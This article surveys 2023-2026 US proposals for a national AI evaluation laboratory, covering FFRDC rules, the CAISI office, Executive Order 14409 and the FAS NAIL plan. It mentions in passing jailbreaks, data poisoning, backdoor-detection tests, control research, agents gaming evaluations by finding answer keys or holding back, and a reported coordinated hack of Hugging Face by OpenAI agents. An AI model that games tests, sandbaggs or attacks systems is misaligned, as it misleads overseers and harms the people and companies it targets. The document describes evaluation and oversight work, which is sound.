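# Proposals for a US National Laboratory for AI Safety and Evaluation, 2023 to 2026

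## What a national laboratory is, and who tests AI for the US government now

Between 2023 and 2026, think tanks, members of Congress and several government bodies proposed that the United States build a laboratory-scale capacity to test advanced artificial intelligence. The proposals focused on evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Evaluation means structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. A small office in the Commerce Department had already been testing models since the Biden administration. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second, classified process in which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, has the final say. By December 2026 none of the proposals for something larger had become law in the form its backers wanted.

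In the US, "national laboratory" ordinarily means one of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories, such as Los Alamos or Oak Ridge, but some proposals use the term for a new center under another department. The two uses overlap because nearly all of the 17 laboratories, and most of the proposed centers, share the legal form of a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC).

### Sponsor, operator and agreement

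A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research body that the government mainly funds and an outside organization runs. The sponsor is the federal agency that creates the center, funds it and sets its purpose. The operator is the university, nonprofit or company that runs the center and employs its staff.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which builds planetary spacecraft, is a familiar example. NASA sponsors it, and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) operates it. NASA supplies nearly all the money and decides which missions the laboratory takes on, but the engineers who drive the Mars rovers are Caltech employees, not civil servants.

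A sponsoring agreement binds the two sides for up to five years at a time under federal procurement rules, and the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center before renewing. In practice these relationships last for decades; Caltech has run the laboratory for NASA since 1958. The agreement sets out the center's purpose and how much work, if any, it may do for anyone else. Outside work is restricted because FFRDC staff see government plans and companies' confidential data that an ordinary contractor would not. For the same reason, the rules bar the center from competing with private firms for federal contracts and require it to stay free of conflicts of interest.

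An ordinary contractor is much less closely tied to the government. It bids for a defined job, delivers it, and may then sell the same service to the company whose product it has just tested. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science-policy think tank, pointed out in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that FFRDCs do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess, because their agreements restrict outside work. Its examples included MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. An FFRDC can still face pressure from its sponsor, on which it depends heavily.

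The other arrangement is a laboratory whose staff are civil servants. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, works this way, and so does one of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories. The department directs the staff itself, without an operator or a sponsoring agreement, and federal hiring and pay rules apply. An agency that wants an FFRDC instead must show that neither its own staff nor existing contractors can meet the need as effectively, a legal test that any new AI laboratory would face.

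### What it takes to test a frontier model

Testers first need more access to a model than a public chat window gives. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may measure only its refusals, which a determined user might get around. Testing a version with weakened or no safeguards is more informative, but if the developer keeps the model's inner workings private, only the developer can provide that version. Testers also need the model before its public release if their results are to influence the launch. Testing at this stage is called pre-deployment testing.

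Testing also requires computing power. Many current tests concern agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. To find out whether an agent can break into a network, testers build a mock network and let the agent work on it, perhaps for hours. They then repeat the test, since the same model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Every attempt uses computing time, and testing each new version of the model uses more.

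Specialists have to design the tests and interpret the results. It takes a biologist or a chemist to judge whether a set of laboratory instructions would work, and a different kind of expert to judge whether the test itself worked. NIST's testing office has published research on cheating in agent evaluations. An agent that finds the answer key gets a high score that has little to do with its skill, while a model that holds back looks safer than it is.

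Some risks can also only be tested in classified facilities. Checking a model's knowledge of nuclear weapon design against actual designs, or comparing its hacking with the government's secret methods, requires cleared staff, secure rooms and a way to run a commercial model inside them. This requirement is the hardest for a small civilian office to meet alone. It explains much of the interest in the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense FFRDCs, which already have such facilities.

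### The office in the Commerce Department

The existing office began as the AI Safety Institute, set up within NIST in November 2023, a few days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the institute remained. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

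Secretary Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development*. The duties changed less than his remarks suggested. ExecutiveGov reported that the new center, CAISI, would still write security guidance, help industry develop voluntary standards and evaluate models for national security risks. NIST (2025) said CAISI would remain inside the agency and serve as industry's main government contact for testing.

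A third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), followed in the autumn of 2026. It probably comes from an executive order on vocabulary that Trump signed on 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order is number 14434, according to *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence* (Mills, 2026). It directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though the legal definition stays the same, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). NIST updated its general page on AI, now headed *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order was signed. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the name CAISSI by 12 October. The timing fits, but the reporting does not show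 that the order singled out this office.

Usage has remained inconsistent. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in December. NIST's page for the center has the new name at the top and a "CAISI Assessment" further down. Most of the later proposals also use the name CAISI.

That page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the center a wide remit for a small office. The center is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It is also to assess foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and compare them with American ones. Its diplomatic job is to guard against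 foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome to US companies.

Most American testing depends on voluntary agreements, because no federal law requires developers to hand over their models. The first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. They gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The briefing notes as weaknesses that the agreements did not provide for informing the public about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

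The second gap narrowed in May 2026, when the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. The agreements were renegotiated versions of earlier deals. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, CAISI could now run tests in classified environments and would study models with reduced or absent safeguards. Although NIST's page refers to unclassified evaluations, the center's work with these companies was no longer limited to them. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the news and called CAISI the right part of government to do this kind of work.

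By then CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The count shows that the office was active, but not how thorough its work was. A comparison of a freely available Chinese model with its American rivals would count as one evaluation, and so would weeks of probing an unreleased American system. CAISI does not need an agreement with a Chinese developer to test a model if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. It has assessed models from DeepSeek and, in the summer of 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

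ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The case for a larger institution thus rests on the condition of an office that had just gained better access to models but was becoming less stable.

### The AI Action Plan

Much of CAISI's work, and much of what later proposals are meant to improve, comes from a White House document of 23 July 2025, *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the drafting. A House Science Committee hearing charter (2026) describes the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

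The plan gave the Commerce Department much of the testing. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, using other agencies' expertise in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It was also to examine adversaries' models for backdoors and malign influence, and to update the government's national security tests as models improved. NIST and CAISI were to publish guidance to help other agencies evaluate AI for their own purposes. The plan also called for federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers and for investment in testbeds, where people can try AI systems under controlled conditions.

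The White House plan set these tasks but could not fund them, because only Congress can appropriate money, and it did not create a new institution to carry them out. Advocates of a laboratory saw an opportunity in this. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, FAS argued that no existing federal institution had the flexibility, scale and technical depth to support the agenda fully. It asked Commerce to sponsor a new FFRDC that would build on CAISI's expertise.

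### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Most of it concerns cybersecurity: defending federal networks, finding software flaws and sharing the fixes. Section 3 covers frontier models and assigns the work on them mainly to the security agencies.

The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) had 60 days to set up the system. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

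Their first task was a classified process for testing a model's advanced cyber capabilities. A model that crosses a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. The terse wording leaves it unclear whether "determination" means setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. FAS reads it as both and objects that nobody outside the process could catch a mistake.

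The second task was a voluntary framework for early access. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This is meant to give operators of critical infrastructure, for example, time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

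The 30 days come before the release to partners, which comes before the general launch. News reports often shorten this to a preview before public release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) did. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month may be plenty for running existing hacking exercises but rather short for designing new ones around a capability nobody expected.

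The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so biological and chemical risks stay with CAISI's voluntary program. It rules out any reading that would create a mandatory license or preclearance for new models. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that agencies would have to rely on existing appropriations. It also noted that the order left unclear what resources the benchmarking would need and which organizations should do the technical work, questions that proposals for a laboratory try to answer.

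*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a White House official said in early August that the framework was complete and had met its deadline. The administration did not release the text, so outsiders could not judge it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

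Some details of the framework emerged from a closed meeting on 4 August between White House officials and more than ten AI companies, which the Chinese business outlet Yicai covered in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). The framework applied only to closed models, not to those whose weights anyone can download. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so calling the framework "complete" seems a slight overstatement. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury secretary and the Commerce secretary were leading the work together, with no single department or official in overall charge.

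Companies' cooperation may also be less voluntary than the word suggests. In mid-June, less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a directive that led Anthropic to take two of its most advanced models offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, with officials approving access case by case. 高 quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who called the result a system of "soft compliance": once the White House decides that a model is a security risk, its developer has little room to refuse. That seems true of the largest American companies, and it means their cooperation depends on who is in the White House and on powers that Congress did not design for testing AI.

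Technology leaders added to the voluntary arrangements in September by signing an accord at the White House on the day of the renaming order (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). That month, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" on safety. ABC News found that by November the administration had not explained how it would check whether they were doing it.

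### The main proposals in order

- **October 2023:** The TEST AI Act, a Senate bill, would have NIST and the Energy Department cooperate on AI testbeds.
- **April 2024:** The Future of AI Innovation Act, also in the Senate, would give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law.
- **July 2024:** The Department of Energy AI Act would build a large AI research program around the Energy Department's laboratories.
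- **June 2025 or later:** FAS proposes the National AI Laboratory, a new FFRDC with the Commerce Department as sponsor.
- **September 2025:** The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a mandatory testing program in the Energy Department.
- **2026:** A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act outlines assessment and security testing for frontier models.
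- **October 2026:** FAS proposes that the Defense Department use existing FFRDCs as outside assessors under Executive Order 14409.

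## A new AI laboratory sponsored by the Commerce Department

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposed that the Commerce Department sponsor a new FFRDC called the National AI Laboratory (NAIL). The proposal appeared in a memo published sometime between late July 2025, when the White House released the AI Action Plan, and early April 2026. CAISI, which is part of NIST, would supervise the laboratory's work. FAS also describes a smaller, cheaper prototype that the department could start with instead.

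### The case for a new center

FAS counts nearly two fifths of the Action Plan's recommendations as involving Commerce, though Commerce may not lead all of them, and the count is a poor measure of the technical work they require. Much of that work needs people who know frontier models well. For example, an official deciding whether to restrict exports of a model needs to know what a foreign buyer could do with it, and anyone writing a standard test needs to know whether its results predict how a model behaves outside the test.

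The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that works on technology and national security, had also proposed building up Commerce. The first objective in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* was for the department to lead the country's AI future.

Commerce does not have enough qualified people, and FAS doubts that it can hire them. Federal recruitment is slow, pay caps keep salaries far below what AI companies offer, and a senior researcher who owns shares in one of those companies may have trouble taking a government job. The operator of an FFRDC has much more freedom over pay and hiring. It can also offer researchers the chance to work on basic questions and publish the answers, which many companies don't. FAS points out that many top industry researchers have been looking for university posts despite the much lower pay, and thinks a laboratory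 with a public mission could attract people like them.

This is plausible for research on how to measure AI models, but less so for tests of unreleased models, which depend on companies' confidential information. Some results, such as a prompt that reliably gets weapons advice out of a model, should stay secret anyway. A researcher who left a company in order to publish might spend half their time on work they couldn't publish. CAISI's record is not encouraging, since it had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

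Congress could also address the hiring problem directly. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes the same complaints about pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell their shares. It wants Congress to create a special hiring authority for "Highly Qualified AI Experts" and a part-time reserve of technologists. If that worked, CAISI could hire many of the people FAS hopes to attract, which would remove much of the argument for a separate laboratory.

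### What the laboratory would do

FAS proposes four missions for NAIL. The first is the science of AI, which for FAS mostly means measurement. Researchers would develop evaluations that allow fair comparisons between models and predict performance on real tasks. At present, a high score on an exam-style test is weak evidence that a model will be safe as a medical assistant, for example, or able to manage someone's money.

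The second mission is to turn those methods into standards. The laboratory would work with industry on common ways to evaluate models, and would support American efforts to have other countries adopt them. FAS expects foreign customers to buy American AI more readily if they trust the tests it has passed. It also worries that rival governments will promote their own standards if the United States has no credible ones to offer.

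NAIL's third mission is to study security risks. It would look for hidden backdoors in foreign models and for weaknesses in American ones. These weaknesses include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. NAIL would also study whether attackers could extract information about biological weapons from models. FAS thinks staff could do much of this work without classified information, though some staff would need clearances, for example to check whether a model can leak a particular secret.

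The same mission includes technical research on interpretability, robustness and control, which the Action Plan had called a priority. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. Robustness research aims to make models behave reliably when given strange or hostile inputs. Control research looks for ways to keep an AI system within limits even if it behaves badly.

The fourth mission is to help Commerce decide which models and chips need export controls. NAIL's experts would also advise on trade negotiations and how to promote American exports.

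FAS wants the laboratory to do both long-term research and quick evaluations. It would test new models regularly, respond to urgent security problems, and use its results to help write buying guidelines for federal agencies. FAS argues that the quick work requires deep research, which also helps attract good people. That seems right, because tests go out of date and someone has to invent new ones. The danger is that urgent requests will crowd out the research. A commerce secretary who needs an assessment of a new Chinese model within days will not care much about a three-year project on measurement theory, and FAS does not propose reserving a share of the budget for long-term research.

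### Trade and safety

FAS wrote the memo for an administration that had just dropped the word "safety" from the name of its testing office, and the memo's emphasis on commerce reflects that change. Two of the four missions, standards and export controls, are largely about trade. FAS justifies even the science of AI partly on the grounds that customers will not adopt products they cannot trust. It sums up the laboratory's purpose as delivering the administration's "commercial AI agenda".

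Its examples of harm are mostly everyday ones, such as leaked personal data, toxic content and an AI agent that misspends its owner's money. It mentions biological weapons briefly and refers only indirectly, through the research on control, to the possibility that a highly capable model might escape human control.

Much of the technical work would be the same under either description. A test of whether safeguards hold is as useful to an exporter who wants to reassure a customer as to someone worried about terrorism. The difference would matter when money was short or a result was embarrassing. If NAIL found a serious flaw in an American model just as Commerce was promoting it to an allied government, Commerce would have reasons both to publicize the finding and to keep it quiet.

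The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. NAIL would face a similar conflict between promotion and safety, though the comparison is imperfect because NAIL would have no regulatory powers.

### TACK and the full laboratory

The smaller version is the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge (TACK). It would have dozens of researchers and support staff and might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, the one center Commerce already sponsors. FAS admits that TACK could not cover everything the Action Plan asks of Commerce. It is meant to do some useful work quickly and show that the larger laboratory is worth building.

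It is unclear how quickly a small center could open. It would need less time than a large one to hire staff and find computers, but approval would take just as long, because the legal procedure for creating an FFRDC is the same for forty people as for seven hundred.

FAS compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute instead of giving a budget. The institute, Carnegie Mellon's FFRDC for the Defense Department, has roughly 700 staff and spends about $130 million a year. That is a little under $190,000 per employee for all costs, including salaries, buildings and equipment. A laboratory that had to hire people away from AI companies and buy a lot of computing power would probably need a larger budget or a smaller staff.

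FAS keeps the cost down by having the laboratory mainly experiment on models that others have trained. Training an industry-scale model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while FAS estimates that computing for the laboratory's experiments would cost millions of dollars a year, depending on the size of the effort. That estimate may be low for a center that tests AI agents, because those tests use a lot of computing time.

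The laboratory might also train small models of its own to check its tests. For instance, researchers could plant a backdoor in a small model and see whether their detection method finds it. With a commercial model, they would not know how many backdoors the method had missed.

The rest of the budget would pay for programmers, administrators, computer support and policy staff who can deal with companies and other agencies. FAS leaves open whether the laboratory should buy its own clusters of AI chips or rent computing power from cloud providers.

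### Who would run it

Commerce and NIST would set the laboratory's priorities through its contracts, and researchers could suggest their own topics. FAS does not choose an operator. It adopts the rule of thumb that the sponsor should decide what it wants to achieve and let the laboratory decide how. The rule comes from a panel of experts in a paper by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which itself operates FFRDCs.

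FAS notes complaints that the Energy Department, after criticism of how it managed its laboratories, tightened its oversight until it was micromanaging them. Other critics worry that agencies oversee their centers too little, renewing FFRDC contracts without looking hard at the alternatives and letting centers drift beyond their original missions. Much of the recruitment argument for the new laboratory depends on the promise of research freedom, which would require the Commerce Department to limit its own interference.

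CAISI would coordinate standards and technical policy within the government and oversee NAIL. FAS wants the two to share information often and even exchange staff. It also wants CAISI to grow, so NAIL would supplement the office rather than replace it.

A NIST Foundation would complete the arrangement. This nonprofit would raise private and philanthropic money for the agency, much as the CDC Foundation does for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The idea predates NAIL. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate*, written while NIST was taking on its duties under President Biden's executive order, asked Congress to authorize the foundation with strong ethics and oversight rules. Those rules would be important because AI companies and people who have grown rich from them are among the most likely donors.

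The foundation would run fellowships and bring outside experts together with NIST. FAS does not think it could support large-scale technical work for years, so the laboratory would not depend on it. This independence is useful because the foundation needs its own act of Congress.

### Whether an existing center could do the work

Federal procurement rules set ten conditions for creating an FFRDC (48 CFR 35.017-2, *Establishing or changing an FFRDC*). The hardest for NAIL is the first, which requires the sponsor to ensure that existing sources "cannot effectively meet" its special research needs.

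FAS rejects all the obvious candidates. The Software Engineering Institute has deep expertise in building AI systems, but its mission is to develop new capabilities for the Defense Department. The National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which the nonprofit MITRE operates for NIST, concentrates on security and does not evaluate models in general. Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley, both Energy Department laboratories, have significant AI programs, but these are meant to use AI for scientific discovery. AI companies and universities study some of the same questions, but not comprehensively, and FAS thinks the government needs experts who can act in the public interest.

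Most of these objections concern the centers' missions. FAS does not argue that Carnegie Mellon's engineers would be unable to evaluate a frontier model. Missions can change, and Commerce could ask MITRE to add frontier models to the cybersecurity center's work. The ten conditions for creating an FFRDC also apply to changing its basic purpose, so the formalities would be no lighter, but the department would start with an operator and a staff. FAS recognizes the overlap and advises Commerce to draw a clear line between the two centers.

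Commerce could also send work to a center that another agency sponsors. *FAR Overhaul*, the administration's rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), allows this if the sponsor agrees, the private sector cannot supply the work, and the task fits the center's mission or "special competency". Testing AI software seems to fit the Software Engineering Institute. But the institute is a Defense center and will put Defense's work first, which could be a serious problem when Commerce needs an answer about a new model within days.

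In October 2026, FAS proposed that the existing centers serve as outside assessors of frontier models for the Defense Department. This is compatible with its earlier proposal, because a Defense center working for Defense stays within its mission. But the new proposal makes it hard to argue that the existing centers lack the skills.

NIST took a step in this direction in December 2025, when it announced $20 million for two AI centers with MITRE, one for manufacturing and one for defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The centers' tasks, which are close to NAIL's third mission, include developing evaluations, countering adversaries' use of AI and reducing the risks of relying on insecure AI. NIST said the partnership would draw on MITRE's long history of operating FFRDCs. Budget officials could reasonably question whether Commerce needs another center.

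The MITRE centers mostly develop AI agents for manufacturers and for the defense of infrastructure. In August 2026 NIST gave them two of its efforts under the Genesis Mission, a national program to use AI to speed up research, which suggests that applying AI will remain their main work (NIST 2026). NIST describes no work at the centers that resembles long-term research on how to measure general-purpose models.

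NIST also opened a testbed, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), researchers can use it to test models in an isolated environment on data that NIST has withheld, so a model cannot have memorized the answers. This overlaps with what TACK would do, but participation is voluntary and the first tasks are in image analysis, which is very different from testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

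CAISI is the existing source that poses the biggest problem for FAS's case, because it already evaluates frontier models and since May 2026 has been able to run some of its tests in classified settings. FAS therefore has to argue that CAISI cannot do enough of this work, or do it in enough depth, under federal hiring rules. The wording of the regulations helps a little. Under the general policy in *FAR Overhaul*, FFRDCs serve needs that existing resources cannot meet "as effectively", which is easier to show than that they cannot meet them at all.

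The strength of FAS's answer depends on what Commerce says it needs. If the department wants several hundred people doing long-term research on frontier models for its own purposes, none of the centers FAS considers offers that, and the claim holds up. If it wants forty more people to run tests that CAISI has designed, MITRE or Carnegie Mellon could probably supply them sooner. The full laboratory therefore has the better legal case, but Commerce could more easily afford TACK, the version that an existing center could most easily replace.

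### The other conditions

The government must have enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work. FAS says that CAISI would provide it. This is sound in principle, because judging research takes fewer people than doing it. But CAISI still had no permanent director in November 2026, and a laboratory with better pay would recruit from the same small pool of specialists, possibly including CAISI's own staff.

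Commerce must also provide reasonably steady support. FAS concedes that this may require continuing help from the congressional appropriations committees, depending on the laboratory's size. The MITRE award shows that NIST can find $20 million, close to a year's budget for TACK, and NIST said it would rely on existing resources. But one award doesn't show that NIST can provide steady support, and a laboratory on the scale of the Software Engineering Institute would almost certainly need money from Congress every year.

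The operator must also be autonomous or a clearly separate unit of a larger organization, work in the public interest, have no organizational conflicts of interest and disclose the center's affairs to its sponsor. FAS says that Commerce and NIST must find a suitable contractor, and that many universities and nonprofits have relevant expertise, including nonprofits that specialize in measuring AI. It does not show that any of them could meet these conditions. An organization that knows frontier models well may have learned about them by working with the developers, and if it takes their money, it would have to stop that work or separate it from the laboratory. If many organizations are capable, it is also harder to argue that existing sources cannot meet the need.

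The sponsor has to define the center's purpose clearly enough to separate its work from work that other organizations should do. FAS does not address this requirement separately, and NAIL would have difficulty meeting it because its duties run from basic research to export controls, federal purchasing guidelines and workforce training. Private companies that sell AI testing could also complain that a government-funded laboratory was taking their customers. A narrower mission, perhaps limited to tests that require confidential or classified access, would be easier to defend.

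FAS also does not say how Commerce would control costs, which it must do to ensure that it pays reasonable prices. Ordinary contract audits might be enough. Members of Congress would probably still ask about salaries, since the freedom to pay more than the civil service is one of the main reasons for choosing an FFRDC. The ban on manufacturing in quantity should not be a problem for a laboratory that tests software.

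### Notices, approval and renewal

Before creating an FFRDC, an agency must publish a notice of intent and invite comments. FAS tells Commerce to expect at least three notices over 90 days, which was the rule before the Trump administration began rewriting the procurement regulations. The new chapter on research contracts appeared on 24 July 2025 (*New Model Deviation Text Posted*, 2025), one day after the Action Plan.

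As the National Law Review explains, the new text applies to an agency only once the agency adopts it through a "class deviation", a formal decision to depart from the published regulation. Commerce adopted it on 19 December 2025 in its *Class Deviation from the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). FAS's description of the procedure may well have been correct when it was written, but Commerce now follows a simpler one.

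*FAR Overhaul* requires Commerce to publish only one notice, at least 90 days before the contract action. This reduces paperwork but saves little time. The other conditions are much the same as before. Commerce can skip the notice if a law requires the new center, so an act of Congress ordering the department to create NAIL would save three months, excluding the time needed to pass it.

The rules may change again. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) that the government proposed a permanent version of the research chapter on 18 September 2026, with 30 days for comments. Wiley adds that some of the proposed rules go further than the text agencies had already adopted.

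FAS also says that the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, must review the plan, but neither the old nor the new list of conditions includes that step. Both require Commerce to notify a different White House body, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to get approval from the head of the department. The budget office would still have considerable influence, because it reviews the department's spending requests before they go to Congress, and funding for a laboratory it opposed would be hard to include.

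None of the ten conditions requires an act of Congress. The Defense Department, Homeland Security and NASA must send Congress a report and wait 60 days before spending defense appropriations on an FFRDC created since June 1986, but that requirement does not name Commerce. Commerce has also set up an FFRDC before. It published its first notice for the cybersecurity center in April 2013 and chose MITRE to run it in September 2014. A 2002 law explicitly allowed Homeland Security, FAS's other precedent, to create its centers.

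The last step is the sponsoring agreement, which can last no more than five years before it must be renewed. It must settle who owns the center's equipment if the relationship ends, and that equipment would be worth many millions of dollars if NAIL buys its own AI chips. The review before each renewal would have to consider whether another source could now do the work and whether the laboratory had stayed objective and quick to respond. Commerce would therefore have to reconsider the case for using existing centers at least every five years. If Commerce decided to withdraw, it would have to offer other agencies that used the laboratory a chance to take over as sponsor. If none did, the laboratory would close.

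## Using existing research centers and laboratories

Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up after the first announcement, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and AI can change a lot in that time. The alternative is to give the work to centers that already have staff, computers and secure rooms. An official advisory committee suggested this in 2023, before FAS proposed NAIL, and several senators and FAS itself have since proposed versions of it.

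### The AI Lead Rapid Response Team

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of experts from companies, universities and civil society groups, advised the president on AI. In October 2023 it recommended that the government set up an AI Lead Rapid Response Team (ALRT). Several organizations were already collecting reports of AI failures, and AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) describes these efforts as important but piecemeal, and no substitute for a permanent institution.

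ALRT would have cataloged incidents and vulnerabilities, from deepfake videos in circulation to systems that leak their users' data. It would also have studied slower dangers, such as AI's effect on the stability of financial markets. The team would have tested models and helped developers with red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). It would have coordinated the response to serious threats, including chemical and biological ones, across commercial, civilian government and military networks. ALRT would therefore have needed to do open, restricted and classified work in one organization.

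No single department could easily cover all of this, so the committee wanted several to share the sponsorship. Commerce would lead, drawing on NIST's guidance on managing AI risks, and interested agencies such as Defense or Energy would support it.

The committee preferred an FFRDC because the work was a government responsibility that depended on companies' trust. A developer might have to reveal confidential information about its models, and would presumably do so more willingly to a body that was not a competitor. The committee thought several existing FFRDCs had the capability and the mission to do the job, so it did not ask for a new one, and it wanted to rely as far as possible on existing legal authority and funding. It did not give a budget or choose an operator, though the only center it discussed at any length was Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

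The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute the following month. By December the committee was recommending how to implement the new institute, according to the list of the committee's publications in NIST's *NAIAC* (2025). Civil servants in the Commerce Department took on the model testing that the committee had wanted ALRT to do.

### The emergency response team of 1988

The committee's main evidence that an existing center could move quickly was the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). The committee dated this example to the mid-1980s, but the events took place in 1988. The Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, began spreading across the early internet on 2 November that year and hit about 6,000 computers.

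William Scherlis, then at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, wrote a memo recommending a "National Computer Infection Action Team". Twelve days after the worm struck, DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute, and the two agreed to start a team in Pittsburgh. DARPA announced it on 6 December, less than five weeks after the worm, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). NAIAC says the team had its baseline capabilities within several months.

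DARPA could move this fast because the institute already had a contract, a building and engineers, and because the first job was fairly simple. The National Academies' *Emergency Response Teams* explains that an informal network of internet users had dealt with the worm, and that CERT gave people a permanent place to call and access to experts around the country. In its press release, DARPA (1988) described the team as a service for researchers on the internet and a prototype for similar teams elsewhere.

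People whose computers had stopped working wanted CERT's help. A company about to launch a model may be less eager for testers to find the model's flaws, but testers need the company's cooperation as well as a lot of computing power. The CERT precedent is therefore good evidence that an existing center could quickly start cataloging AI incidents and coordinating responses, but much weaker evidence of how soon one could test frontier models.

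In November 2023, the Software Engineering Institute announced an AI Security Incident Response Team, which analyzes threats and security incidents involving AI and studies how to fix the underlying weaknesses (Carnegie Mellon University, *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024), the institute's researchers had decided in the summer of 2023 that they needed such a team, so NAIAC did not prompt its creation. Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question* reported that the team's sponsors were in the Defense and Homeland Security departments, so Commerce did not lead it either.

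By the summer of 2026 the team was helping to run FLARE-AI, a website close to ALRT's catalog, where anyone can report a flaw in an AI system. The institute's experts had also advised on the project. Previously, someone who found a flaw would often tell only one company, even if dozens of products used the same underlying model. A user can now send the report to the institute, whose staff check it and, if necessary, warn all the affected companies. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes the process as an adaptation of the one CERT uses for ordinary software. This work is useful, but unlike pre-deployment testing, which is supposed to find problems before release, it starts when somebody notices a problem, usually in a product that people are already using.

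### Outside assessors for the Defense Department

In a memo that the Federation of American Scientists published on 9 October 2026, Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed that existing centers do this earlier testing. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI agents had coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) presents the incident as an example of how quickly hypothetical risks had become real.

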